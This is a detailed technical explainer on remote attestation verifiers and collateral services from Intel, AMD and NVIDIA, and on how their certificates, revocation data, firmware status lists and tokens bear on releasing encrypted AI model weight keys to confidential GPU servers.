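# Hosted attestation verifiers from Intel, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and AMD, and the trust placed in them

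## What an attestation verifier does, and what a hosted one takes over

Remote attestation lets one computer prove to another, over a network, what hardware it has and what software it started with. The hardware signs a report on its state, and the other party checks the report before sending anything secret. Checking it properly takes specialist knowledge and a steady supply of certificates and firmware data, so many users leave the work to an online service. Intel, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google run such services, while AMD publishes the certificates needed to check its processors.

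A company that has trained an AI model may want to run it on a rented GPU server. It copies the encrypted weights to the server but keeps the decryption key, which it releases only if the server proves that it is in a state the company has approved. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its design for such deployments explains that AI labs protect their models by serving them through their own cloud interfaces, while business customers want to process their data on machines they control. Encrypted weights and a conditional key are meant to satisfy both. On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA extended the idea from virtual machines to whole dedicated servers, with a product for frontier developers who use other companies' hardware, according to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网).

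### The key-release example

The server can offer proof because it contains trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a processor or GPU that hide code and data from the machine's operator and can prove what they are running. A GPU server needs one on the CPU and one on the GPU. The CPU runs a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the hardware encrypts with keys that the host's software never has. The GPU starts in its own confidential mode, with its links to the CPU and to other GPUs encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this arrangement as protecting the weights in CPU memory, in GPU memory and in transit between them.

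Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for releasing the weights key. The confidential VM creates a single-use key pair and requests evidence from the hardware. This evidence is a signed report containing the hardware's identity, firmware versions and measurements, along with the VM's new public key. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration that the machine loaded, so changing one byte of the VM's image changes the measurement. The company's key service verifies the evidence, encrypts the weights key to the VM's public key and sends it back. Only the VM that holds the private key can decrypt it. Without this encryption, the operator, whose network carries all the traffic, could forward evidence from a genuine VM and read the weights key from the reply.

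To check the evidence, a verifier also needs collateral: the manufacturer's certificates, lists of revoked certificates, data on which firmware versions are out of date, and reference values, which are the measurements it expects to find. Before the hardware produces the evidence, the verifier sends it a nonce, a fresh random number that the hardware must include in what it signs. Without the nonce, the operator could record good evidence, then load different software and replay the recording.

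The standard vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, includes the protection of machine-learning models among its use cases and divides the checking between two roles. The verifier appraises the evidence by comparing signatures, versions and measurements with a policy, and states a result. The relying party acts on the result under its own policy. In the example, the relying party is the company's key service, which releases or withholds the key. One program can play both roles. When separate programs play them, the result travels between them as an attestation token, a statement that the verifier signs, usually in the JSON Web Token format that websites use for logins.

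### The steps of an appraisal

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the three checks that make up a minimal appraisal: a valid signature under the manufacturer's certificates, a measurement that matches a trusted reference, and a fresh nonce. A verifier that guards something as valuable as model weights must do more.

1. It checks the signature on the evidence and looks for its nonce. A match proves that the hardware signed after the nonce existed. It does not date the contents, since the hardware may have taken the measurements at boot, weeks before.

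2. It follows the certificate chain from the signing key up to the manufacturer's root certificate. For an NVIDIA GPU the chain has five certificates, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of these GPUs: two come from the GPU itself and three, including the root, from the driver. The verifier must hold its own trusted copy of the root, because anyone can make up a root certificate and send it along. (NVIDIA's procedure validates the chain first and the signature second, which comes to the same thing.)

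3. It asks whether the issuer has revoked any certificate in the chain. One way is OCSP, the Online Certificate Status Protocol. The certificates behind the reference values need the same treatment. For those that cover its GPU driver, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists three possible answers, good, revoked and unknown, and a separate field records whether the response contained the nonce from the request. Someone has to decide in advance what "unknown" should lead to.

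4. It compares the firmware versions with the oldest ones it still considers safe. Old firmware can be perfectly genuine and have a published hole in it. Some chips build the version into their identity: Niemi, Sovio and Ekberg, in *Towards Interoperable Enclave Attestation*, describe how AMD's SEV-SNP processors can derive a key from a chip secret together with the firmware's version numbers, so that a firmware update also changes the key.

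5. It checks that debugging is off. A TEE in debug mode may run exactly the right code on real hardware and still let the host read its memory.

6. It compares the measurements with the reference values. Equality is the usual test, though Birkholz and colleagues also allow ranges and sets of acceptable values.

7. It applies the rest of the policy. This is where a customer's own conditions come in, such as a requirement for one particular VM image or a refusal of firmware that is safe but not current.

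8. It writes the outcome into a token, usually with an expiry time, and signs the token with its own key.

For the GPU server, a verifier has to do this twice, once for the CPU and once for the GPU, with different certificates and reference values. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs* (Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues) describes a joint procedure that Intel and NVIDIA worked out in 2023. Intel's service appraises the CPU evidence and NVIDIA's the GPU evidence, and the key broker releases the model key only after both pass. A pass for the CPU alone would give the company no evidence about the GPU, where the weights spend most of their time.

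Even a flawless appraisal has limits, and these apply to hosted verifiers too. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for almost exactly this kind of key release. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorized key or from one that an attacker has already extracted from the hardware. The standard's public test suite also uses synthetic evidence and skips the GPU's cryptographic checks, so a pass confirms the logic of the code but provides little information about any real machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists other risks that attestation leaves open, namely vulnerable inference software inside the VM, side channels and physical attack. NVIDIA also describes the attestation exchange as typically a one-time event at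 startup, so a company relying on it learns what the server launched but has to infer from the design of the software that nothing has gone wrong since.

### Passport and background check

The verifier's answer can reach the key service by two routes, which Birkholz and colleagues name after familiar paperwork.

In the passport pattern, the confidential VM sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a token and presents the token to the key service, much as a traveler gets a passport from one authority and shows it to another. The key service doesn't need to contact the verifier when it releases a key, provided it already has the public key for checking the token's signature. The VM can keep the token and present it again, to the same relying party or to others.

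That convenience means the key service has to check the token's age. If its clock agrees with the verifier's, it can refuse any token that has expired or was issued longer ago than a limit it chooses. Without synchronized clocks, the pattern needs two nonces, one from the verifier to show that the evidence is new and one from the key service to show that the presentation is new. The verifier's nonce doesn't stop someone from presenting an old token.

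In the background-check pattern, the VM sends its evidence to the key service, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result. An employer might similarly ask a university about an applicant's degree. The key service can fetch a nonce from the verifier beforehand and pass it to the VM, to confirm that the result is newer than the nonce. It has to interpret only the result, not the evidence. However, every key release has to wait for the verifier's result, whereas a passport remains usable until it expires. In both patterns the verifier receives the evidence, including the machine's firmware versions, which Birkholz and colleagues note would help an attacker choose a target.

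The route also affects what the company can investigate later. With background checks, the raw evidence passes through the company's own systems, so it can keep a copy, run a second verifier on it, or re-examine it after a dispute. With passports, the company normally has only the token, unless it requires the VM to send the evidence too.

Intel's *Attestation patterns* describes how both routes work in Intel's live service. The service returns a signed token unless an error occurs, even when the evidence matches none of the customer's policies. The token lists which policies matched and which did not. A key service that checked only for a genuine Intel signature would therefore release the key even to a server that had failed all of the customer's policies.

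### Four things a company can outsource

Doing all of this in-house is hard. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call validating attestation documents correctly a potentially challenging engineering task with security pitfalls. In a survey by IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestation, according to VentureBeat. A company can hand over the certificates, the reference values, the appraisal and the release decision separately, so "using a hosted verifier" can mean several arrangements.

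Certificates have to come from outside, because every attestation ends at a component that nothing else on the device can verify. Niemi and colleagues stress that a verifier can only authenticate this root of trust, usually through a signature that leads back to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that certified a false key could make a nonexistent chip pass as genuine, no matter who ran the verifier. The company can narrow its trust, for example by accepting only particular machines that it knows are in a guarded building instead of every genuine chip of a given model. This is worth considering when physical possession makes attacks possible.

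The company can compute the reference value, or expected measurement, for its own VM image, especially if it can rebuild the image and get an identical result. It cannot do this for GPU firmware, whose source code it usually does not have, so it takes those values from NVIDIA. A wrong value from NVIDIA would lead an honest verifier to approve a bad machine. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* shows separate services for reference values, revocation and appraisal, with a local program as an alternative to the appraisal service. A company can therefore use NVIDIA's values and do the comparison itself.

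People usually use "hosted verifier" to mean a service that performs the appraisal. Outsourcing the appraisal was at first compulsory for Intel's SGX, an earlier kind of TEE. Niemi and colleagues recount that only Intel's online service could verify the evidence until Intel released tools that let others run their own servers. Outsourcing is now optional, and product companies make the choice for their customers. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the AI company's encrypted hosting product uses Intel Trust Authority, Intel's hosted verifier. Cohere's *Security Model* lists that service, along with the CPU and the GPU, in the product's trusted computing base, the set of things that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Responsibility for the appraisal can also be split between two parties. *TrustMee* (2026), a proposal for distributing verification code along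 with the evidence, separates the vendor that writes and signs the code for a given chip from the operator that runs it and signs the result, and a fault on either side can produce a false pass.

A company can also hand the decision to release the key to a cloud provider, by storing the key in the provider's key management service and writing its conditions there as an access policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this the most convenient option, but warn that an attacker who took over the company's administrator account could edit the policy, grant themselves access and decrypt the weights without forging any evidence. Running the key service on the company's own machines removes that risk, but the company then has to build the service securely and validate the attestation correctly. A third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Under NVIDIA's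 threat model, the system does not protect against a compromised administrator of attestation or key release.

If the company keeps the decision and outsources the rest, its key service receives a token and can check that the expected verifier signed it, that it has not expired, that it is tied to the right nonce, that the required policies matched, and that it identifies the public key to which the service is about to encrypt. Leaving out one of these checks can defeat the protection. None of them repeats the appraisal, so a verifier that skipped the revocation check or compared the firmware with the wrong list could issue a token identical to a correct one. Birkholz and colleagues present it as an advantage that the relying party needs a trust relationship with only one entity instead of many, and for a small team it is. But it also means that a single mistake or compromise at that entity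 is enough to release the key, so it is important to know, for each service, what the relying party can still check for itself.

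## The certificates and revocation data that AMD and Intel distribute

AMD distributes the collateral for its processors through its Key Distribution Service (KDS), and Intel does so through its Provisioning Certification Service (PCS). NVIDIA has its own services for GPUs. The KDS and the PCS supply signed files that every verdict depends on, but they leave the appraisal to others, so they are not verifiers.

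### One lookup in AMD's service

An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wiki page describes AMD's KDS as a distribution point for endorsements and the verifier as the party that examines the evidence. The KDS never receives the evidence, the nonce or the VM's measurement. A request to it contains a product name, a chip identifier and some version numbers, which are not enough to assess a VM.

Suppose the rented GPU server has a Milan-generation AMD EPYC processor. The processor signs its evidence with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines this as a private key unique to one chip running one combination of firmware versions. To check the signature, the verifier needs the matching public key and proof that the key belongs to a genuine AMD chip.

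1. The verifier reads the chip's identifier and firmware levels from the evidence. A Milan identifier is 64 bytes long. There are four levels, for the bootloader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the CPU microcode. Each is a security version number, which only ever goes up.

2. It sends the product name, the identifier and the levels to the KDS in an ordinary web request.

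3. The KDS generates a certificate on the spot and returns it. The certificate contains the VCEK's public key, the chip identifier and the levels, and it is valid for seven years.

4. The verifier downloads two more certificates for the Milan line. One belongs to the AMD SEV Key, which signs VCEK certificates. The other belongs to the AMD Root Key, which signs the certificate of the AMD SEV Key. If the root matches the verifier's own trusted copy, the chain is complete.

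5. It downloads AMD's revocation list for Milan and confirms that nothing in the chain is on it.

The verifier can now check the signature on the evidence and compare the levels in the evidence with those in the certificate. It still has to do the rest of the appraisal, including comparing the VM's measurement with a reference value.

In a real example on the IETF page, a request for one Milan chip on April 16, 2025 returned a certificate valid from April 15, 2025 to April 15, 2032. AMD sets the start date a day early to allow for customers whose clocks are wrong. The request left out the firmware levels, and AMD treats a missing level as zero, so this certificate belongs to the key for the lowest possible versions. It would not verify evidence that the same chip signed under current firmware, so a verifier that left out the levels would reject a good machine.

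### How the firmware version gets into the key

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how the VCEK depends on the firmware. Each chip contains a secret seed. When the chip starts, its permanent boot code hashes the seed 255 − v times, where v is the bootloader's version, so a newer version gets a value that has been hashed fewer times. Firmware at version 7 can compute the value for version 6 by hashing its own value once more, but computing the value for version 8 would require reversing the hash, which is infeasible. The chip repeats the procedure for the later layers of firmware and derives the VCEK from the result.

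An attacker who breaks into old firmware can steal the keys for that version and earlier ones, but not for later ones. A verifier that requires newer firmware will reject anything signed with the stolen keys.

AMD has to be able to work out the same public keys, because the KDS makes each certificate on request and does not store it. AMD almost certainly keeps the chips' seeds, or values derived from them, in the hardware security modules behind the KDS. It invites customers to fetch certificates for firmware that it has not released yet, so that updates don't have to wait for them (although the same specification lists an error for levels above the latest). These advance certificates show that a VCEK certificate by itself proves only which key a chip would have at certain firmware levels. Proving that the chip is running at those levels requires a fresh signature made with that key.

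Even that depends on the seed staying secret. Shen and Qin extracted it from Milan processors with a software-only attack and could then forge evidence for any firmware version. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack relied on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. But a verifier that receives forged evidence will still find a genuine certificate with the newest levels for it in the KDS.

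AMD can also mitigate a vulnerability without raising a version number. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers an attack that requires physical access, which AMD puts outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD released a mitigation for Milan in December 2025 but did not raise the bootloader's level. A separate platform-information bit indicates the mitigation, so a verifier that compared only the levels could not tell a mitigated machine from an unmitigated one. The KDS also does not publish which levels are safe, so whoever runs the verifier has to follow AMD's security bulletins and set the minimum.

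### What AMD's revocation list can revoke

AMD's revocation list follows the usual internet standard and identifies revoked certificates by serial number. But every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero, so the list cannot single out one chip. AMD's specification allows the root key to sign revocation lists and the AMD SEV Key to sign only certificates. The practical target for revocation is therefore the AMD SEV Key, and revoking it would invalidate every chip in the product line. Revoking the Genoa line's key would also invalidate Siena, a separate product that uses Genoa's keys.

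This works poorly against a single stolen seed. AMD could stop issuing certificates for the affected chip, but anyone who already had one could use it until it expired, up to seven years later. A relying party that wants to exclude a particular chip needs its own list of chip identifiers.

### One key for a whole cloud

In November 2022 AMD added a second kind of signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), to its firmware specification. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes each VLEK as unique to one cloud provider and one combination of firmware versions. When a provider enrolls, AMD assigns it a 256-bit seed for each product line, such as Milan. The KDS derives keys from this seed by repeated hashing, and the provider loads them into its machines. According to Shen and Qin, the chip's own VCEK secures the delivery. Roth notes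 that a VM can choose which of the two keys signs its evidence (*crypto*, a change to the Linux kernel that added the loading command).

A VLEK certificate contains the provider's name instead of the chip identifier found in a VCEK certificate. The VLEK chain leads to the same AMD root through a different intermediate key, so a verifier can tell which kind of certificate it has received. The provider needs only one certificate for each product line and set of firmware levels, instead of one for every chip.

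The signature now shows the AI company only that some AMD processor holding this provider's key produced the evidence, not which one. If the company accepts only machines that it knows are in a guarded building, it can't use a VLEK certificate to check a machine against its list. A stolen VLEK also does more damage than a stolen VCEK, which lets an attacker impersonate one chip. With a VLEK, they can impersonate any of the provider's machines in the same product line at the same firmware levels, and probably at lower ones, since anyone can continue the hashing downward.

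The company also has to trust AMD's service and the provider's enrollment. AMD assigns the seed from which the whole fleet's keys are derived, and it identifies a provider by the name on the certificate that the provider's software uses to log in to the KDS. Someone who stole that login might be able to load the provider's key into their own AMD server, and the resulting evidence would still name the provider. Whether AMD would detect this depends on how it checks enrolled providers, which its definition of the VLEK certificate doesn't cover.

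### Intel's equivalent, with an extra link

On an AMD machine, the security processor signs the evidence. Intel instead uses a quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs in an SGX-protected area of memory and signs the evidence with its own key. A second Intel enclave certifies that key using the machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), and Intel certifies the PCK. Both SGX and TDX, Intel's technology for confidential VMs, work this way. Intel's Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) supplies the data a verifier needs to check each of these steps.

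Intel's PCK certificate is the counterpart of AMD's VCEK certificate. According to Intel, a request for one contains the machine's encrypted platform identifier and its patch levels, and the PCS returns the certificate for the best security level that those patches support. An intermediate Intel authority signs the certificate, and Intel's root authority certifies the intermediate. Intel requires an API key to fetch PCK certificates but not the other files.

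Servers with several processors need an extra step, because the processors together form one platform with shared root keys. The operator sends a description of the platform to Intel's Registration Service. Intel checks that it comes from genuine SGX hardware that Intel has not revoked, stores the root keys and later derives the PCK public keys from them. An operator who does not want Intel to keep the root keys can instead send the description with the certificate request, and Intel discards the keys after deriving the PCK. Customers can check the CachedKeys flag in the certificate to see whether Intel keeps a server's root keys.

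Intel's revocation lists cover individual PCK certificates. Intel can therefore exclude a single machine, which AMD's list cannot do.

The PCS also distributes the identity of the quoting enclave, a signed description of Intel's genuine program. The description includes a hash of the key that signed the program, a product number, the required settings and a list of versions with a status for each. The verifier compares these with the enclave's report. Without this check, the verifier could confirm that a real Intel machine was involved but not that Intel's program had signed the evidence.

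The last item is the TCB data, in which Intel publishes its judgment of each firmware level. AMD's service has nothing like it.

### How a verdict changes while the machine stays the same

For each processor type, Intel publishes a signed list of firmware levels, newest first, each with a status. A level for SGX consists of 17 version numbers, and TDX adds 16 more. The verifier goes down the list to the first level where every one of the machine's version numbers is at least as high as the listed one, and gives the machine that level's status. Under Intel's rules, a machine that matches no level is treated as unsupported.

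Intel's documentation includes a sample list with two levels that differ in only one of the SGX numbers, which is 11 in the upper level and 5 in the lower. The upper level has the status "UpToDate" and the lower "OutOfDate". A machine with 11 is therefore up to date, while one with 8 matches only the lower level and is out of date. Intel might later find a flaw and release a fix that raises the number to 12. If it then adds a new level at the top of the list and changes the status of the old top level to "OutOfDate", the machine with 11 becomes out of date, although neither the machine nor the numbers in its evidence have changed.

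The seven statuses include "up to date", "out of date" and "revoked", which means that the platform is not trustworthy. Three others cover machines with current firmware that may still need a configuration change, extra protection in the software, or both. Intel can attach the numbers of the relevant security advisories to a status, which helps a relying party decide what to do with a machine whose status falls between up to date and revoked.

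The verdict also depends on which edition of the list the verifier requests. Intel offers an "early" edition, which usually changes on the day it discloses a flaw, and a "standard" edition, which usually changes 12 months later. If Intel disclosed a flaw on March 1, a verifier using the early edition would mark an unpatched server as out of date that day, while one using the standard edition would probably mark it as up to date until the following March. Both would be applying Intel's data correctly. Intel describes the interval as a grace period, and an operator with thousands of servers to restart may well need one. A company guarding model weights has different priorities and should find out which edition its verifier uses, since the standard edition is the default.

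Intel states that the status alone does not determine whether a relying party should accept a machine. A relying party may accept an out-of-date machine if the missing fixes address only minor problems and it is willing to take the risk. It may also apply stricter requirements than Intel's.

Expiry dates can change a verdict too. In Intel's samples, each list is due for an update 30 days after its issue, and the certificate used to sign the lists has its own expiry date. In 2025 Jun Kimura of Datachain pointed out on Intel's forum that this certificate would expire on May 21 and asked whether Intel would replace it in time. An Intel moderator replied that Intel had issued a new certificate that day. Kimura's attestation system strictly enforced the validity period of all its collateral, and a system that strict would have had to reject every Intel machine if Intel had let the old certificate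 expire without replacing it.

### From Intel's verdict to Intel's data

Intel's first attestation service was once the only verifier for SGX evidence. It relied on Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a signature scheme that proves a genuine Intel processor signed something without revealing which one.

The later design, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), lets third parties build their own verifiers from the PCS data. Intel gives four reasons why some users needed this. Some run large parts of their networks where they cannot reach internet services. Some are "risk-averse in outsourcing trust decisions to third parties". Widely distributed applications, such as peer-to-peer networks, benefit from having no single point of verification. And some environments have requirements that conflict with EPID's privacy. For example, a data center might want to know exactly which of its servers had signed.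 The concern about outsourcing trust decisions applies to every hosted verifier, including Intel's own.

Customers of the old service also depended on Intel's timetable. Intel had planned for the service to start enforcing a set of microcode and software updates from 2022. Sahira_Intel, in *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*, announced a postponement because of feedback from partners and unresolved malfunctions on some of the affected products, with April 18, 2023 as the latest date Intel was aiming for. Until Intel began enforcement, customers could not learn from the service whether a machine had the updates, even if they wanted to require them.

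In 2022 Intel said that data-center customers had moved away from EPID because the newer method gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. By then Intel had dropped EPID from its server processors, starting with the third generation of Xeon Scalable chips, and its old service could not verify evidence from those chips. The service closed on April 2, 2025, according to Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*. Intel recommended two replacements, DCAP and its newer hosted verifier, Trust Authority. Customers that choose DCAP still need Intel's certificates and will find it hard to do without the TCB data, but they can [keep local copies](#) of both.

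### False keys, missing certificates and revocation

The worst thing either company could do is certify a false key, since that would deceive any verifier. A software bug, a government order or a thief with access to the signing key could cause this. If AMD does hold the chips' seeds, an intruder who copied them could probably impersonate real processors without a false certificate, because those processors already have real ones. The same goes for the platform root keys that Intel stores.

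Outsiders would find it hard to notice a false AMD certificate, because AMD keeps no copies, the serial numbers are all zero, and the KDS has no function for listing certificates. A company can partly protect itself by saving the certificates of the machines it uses. The same chip at the same firmware levels should always have the same public key, so a second certificate with a different key would be a warning. The same check works for a VLEK, since a provider should have only one for each product line and set of levels. The check can't detect a false certificate for a chip the company has never seen, so the company would have to refuse unknown chips to be protected against one.

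If a certificate is withheld, a genuine machine can no longer prove what it is, so a careful key service won't release keys to it, and the weights stay secret but unused. AMD's seven-year certificates limit the effect. New machines and those with new firmware are affected first, because each change of firmware level requires a new certificate. For a provider that relies on VLEKs, a refusal by AMD could hold up a firmware update across the whole fleet. Intel's TCB data goes out of date much sooner, within about a month if the samples are typical. Access can also end for ordinary commercial reasons. In *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, Scott_R_Intel gave users of two old versions of the PCS interface six more months, until April 30, 2026, to move to a newer one.

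A vendor can revoke too much as well as too little. If Intel marks a firmware level as revoked, every verifier that follows its data can reject all the machines at that level, whoever owns them. Intel can also use its revocation list to have a single server rejected. A mistaken or forced revocation would therefore remotely disable any workload on the affected machines that has to pass attestation before it gets its keys. AMD's revocation covers a whole product line at once, which gives AMD a strong reason not to use it.

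A late revocation is harder for the relying party to notice because everything keeps working. Verifiers continue to approve machines that the manufacturer knows are unsafe, and with Intel's standard data this normally lasts for about a year after each disclosure. A company can shorten the delay by using the early edition, setting its own minimum levels and blocking chips it has reason to distrust. These measures depend on the flaw being public, so they don't help if a manufacturer learns of a stolen key and doesn't disclose it.

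## Intel Trust Authority

Intel Trust Authority is Intel's hosted verifier. It checks a machine's evidence against the certificates and TCB data from the Provisioning Certification Service (PCS), applies the customer's conditions and signs the result. Intel developed it under the name Project Amber and opened it to the public in September 2023.

### One request, from quote to token

Suppose the AI company's rented GPU server has Intel processors this time, and the company uses the background-check pattern. Its key service first asks Intel for a nonce. According to Intel's *Relying party integration guide* (2023), a nonce lasts 120 seconds, so the rest of the exchange has to finish in that time.

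The key service passes the nonce to the confidential VM, where Intel's client software requests evidence from the processor. Intel calls this evidence a quote. A quote has room for 64 bytes of the VM's own data, which the client fills with a hash of the nonce and the VM's public key. Trust Authority later uses the hash to check the nonce and the key.

The key service sends all of this to Intel, along with an API key that identifies the company's account. Intel verifies the signatures on the quote and applies a built-in policy that customers cannot see or change. For an Intel processor, this policy checks that the quoting enclave and the other components that produce the evidence are genuine and up to date. If they are not, Intel returns an error instead of a token. Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024) warns customers never to rely on the built-in policy alone, because it establishes only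 that Intel can verify the quote, not that the VM is trustworthy.

Intel also looks up the status of the machine's firmware. *Attestation tokens and claims* (Intel, 2026) states that Intel always uses the latest TCB data from the PCS, which could mean either the early or the standard edition. The token contains hashes of the data, and Intel's newer samples also include the data's evaluation number, so a relying party can investigate which edition was used.

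Trust Authority then applies the customer's own policies, which are short programs in Rego, a language for writing access rules. They compare values from the quote with the values the customer expects. The AI company might require a particular VM measurement, a firmware status of "UpToDate" and debugging switched off. An account can have up to ten policies. The company can attach them to its API key or list their identifiers in the request, and a list in the request replaces the attached policies.

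Intel then signs a token containing the measurements, the firmware status, the VM's public key and the result of each policy. The token also identifies the internal services that handled the request, for use with Faithful Verification, Intel's method for checking the verifier. In Intel's samples, the token expires five minutes after issue. The token's header gives a web address for the public key that verifies the signature, but Intel advises relying parties to ignore that address and download the keys from the one Intel publishes. Otherwise, a forger could sign a token with their own key and put their own address in the header.

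### A valid token for a machine that failed

By default, Trust Authority issues a token even to a machine that fails the customer's policies, so the relying party has to read the lists of matched and unmatched policies before it acts. Since April 2024, a customer has been able to turn on an option in the request, PolicyMustMatch, that makes Intel withhold the token unless every specified policy matches.

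The default exists because one token can serve several relying parties with different standards, and because a failed result is useful to someone investigating a machine. But it means that Intel's signature certifies the report, not the machine. A sample token that Intel (2026) published in June would pass any check of its signature, even though it has the firmware status "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories.

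That sample has no matched or unmatched list because nobody had specified a policy. A key service that checked only for unmatched policies would find none and release the key. It should require its own policy's identifier in the matched list. This matters even more in the passport pattern, where the VM makes the request. The VM's software can choose which policies to name and whether to set PolicyMustMatch, so the key service can't infer anything from a token's existence.

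Checking a policy's identifier may not be enough, because an administrator, or an attacker using the administrator's account, can edit the policy without changing its identifier. Intel also puts a hash of each policy in the token, and the key service can compare this hash with one it stored earlier. Storing the hash is safer than giving every relying party the administrator's API key needed to retrieve the policy itself. Intel warns that such a key could compromise the customer's entire configuration.

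Policies are also easy to get wrong, as some of Intel's own examples show. One accepts a GPU if secure boot is on. A sample token in the same document describes a GPU with secure boot on but a measurement that differs from NVIDIA's reference value, and the GPU part of the policy would accept it. Another example requires the field for matching measurements to be false, so it would reject a healthy GPU. Intel offers these examples as illustrations, but they suggest that a company should test its policy on evidence that should fail as well as evidence that should pass.

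Even when Intel's service correctly rejects evidence, the rejection has no effect unless the relying party acts on it. Thales, a security company, sells two related encryption products that send evidence to Intel's service through its key manager. According to one version of Thales' *Integrating with Intel® Tiber™ Trust Services and Intel TDX for Confidential Computing*, a failed attestation does not prevent access to the encrypted data, but according to the version for the sister product, it does. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the use of Intel's verifier alone whether a failed attestation blocks access.

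### What it covers and who can use it

Trust Authority appraises SGX enclaves, TDX confidential VMs, physical and virtual TPMs, and NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Intel has validated the H100 and B200. Its client software can also collect evidence from the H200 and B100, but Intel does not list those as validated.

The TPM support can extend attestation beyond startup. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture measures files as programs open or run them, and Intel can include those measurements in the token. A physical TPM first needs a certificate from Intel for its attestation key. Intel advises customers to attest a virtual TPM only together with the TEE that contains it, because the TEE's evidence shows that the virtual TPM is genuine.

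The regular service still does not support AMD processors. Intel (2025) announced a preview of SEV-SNP support in June 2024 and a version for Azure's AMD machines in May 2025, but both are available only in a pilot environment that customers access through an Intel representative. Intel's current list of supported technologies does not include SEV-SNP. The AI company therefore could not plan to use Trust Authority for the Milan server described earlier, and a company that rents both AMD and Intel machines needs a second verifier.

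At launch, customers bought subscriptions through Intel's sales staff. In June 2025 Intel made the service free for people using TEEs on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud, with optional paid support. Intel still names those three clouds on its product page, but its documentation describes the service as free without that condition and includes customers' on-premises machines. A company that has its own servers or rents from a smaller GPU cloud may need to ask Intel which terms apply. Intel runs separate US and EU regions with different web addresses, and it does not offer the service to customers in mainland China.

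### One token for the CPU and the GPUs

For a GPU server, a customer can request a composite attestation, which covers the confidential VM and up to eight GPUs.

The client collects a quote from the CPU and a report from each GPU, then sends them all to Intel. Intel appraises the CPU quote as usual but forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. NVIDIA checks them against its reference values and returns a signed token. Intel checks the token's signing certificate, copies the claims into a section of its own token and signs that token. If NVIDIA doesn't respond, Intel issues no token.

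The token's GPU section names NVIDIA's service as the issuer, but in Intel's samples it doesn't include NVIDIA's signature. The relying party therefore verifies only Intel's signature and has to trust Intel to report NVIDIA's result accurately. An attacker who controlled Intel's token-signing key could forge passing results for both the GPUs and the CPU.

Since the service opened, customers have been able to make either a single call to Intel or separate calls to Intel and NVIDIA (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Separate calls give the key service two tokens, each signed by a different company, so someone who compromised one company's service could not produce the other's token. But the key service then has to check both tokens and make sure that they belong to the same exchange.

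Passing results for a CPU and a GPU don't by themselves show that the two are connected. Intel collects independent evidence for each, and its sample token contains a different nonce for each. The software in the VM connects them by requesting the GPU's report and setting up an encrypted channel to the GPU. The VM's measurement therefore matters for the GPU result too. If the company doesn't check which software is running in the VM, that software could submit a report from a different genuine GPU.

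Relying parties need to check for failures in a composite token as carefully as they check for failed policies. In another of Intel's samples, the first GPU passes and the second fails because its driver and firmware versions don't match NVIDIA's reference files. The overall GPU result is false, but Intel Trust Authority still issues a token. Intel suggests that the relying party read the individual results and decide whether to take the failing GPU out of service.

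Trust Authority can also use a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier instead of NVIDIA's online appraisal. This copy appears to run within Intel's service, not the customer's. It still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA, so it removes only one live call from each attestation. Using it makes Intel responsible for the GPU appraisal, because Intel runs the verifier and NVIDIA no longer signs a verdict that Intel could check. Intel is still working to make the local verifier handle errors the same way NVIDIA's service does.

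### Independent of the cloud, to a degree

Intel promotes Trust Authority as a neutral third party, independent of cloud providers. This is an advantage over having a cloud provider verify its own machines, because an employee of the provider could not use access to its attestation service to pass off a tampered VM as good. The employee would have to defeat Intel's hardware or find a gap in the customer's policy.

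Intel is hardly a third party when it verifies its own processors. It makes the chip, certifies the chip's key, decides which firmware is current and then judges the machine by that decision. If Intel were slow to mark flawed firmware as out of date, every verifier that relied on its data would also be late, so a customer could not avoid the problem by switching verifiers.

A customer using Intel's processors already has to trust Intel, so using Intel's verifier for them adds no new company to trust, but it does add new ways for Intel to fail. Someone who stole the token-signing key could forge a verdict without needing a machine. The customer also depends on the service's software, the staff who run it and the security of its own account with the service.

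Customers who use Intel Trust Authority still rely on the cloud provider for reference values, the correct measurements against which a quote is checked. A TDX quote contains a measurement called MRTD, which covers the VM's initial contents, mainly the virtual firmware that starts before the operating system. Malicious firmware could undermine everything that loads after it. On Google Cloud, Google supplies this firmware, and Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* directs customers to a Google storage bucket for Google's signed endorsements of the correct measurements.

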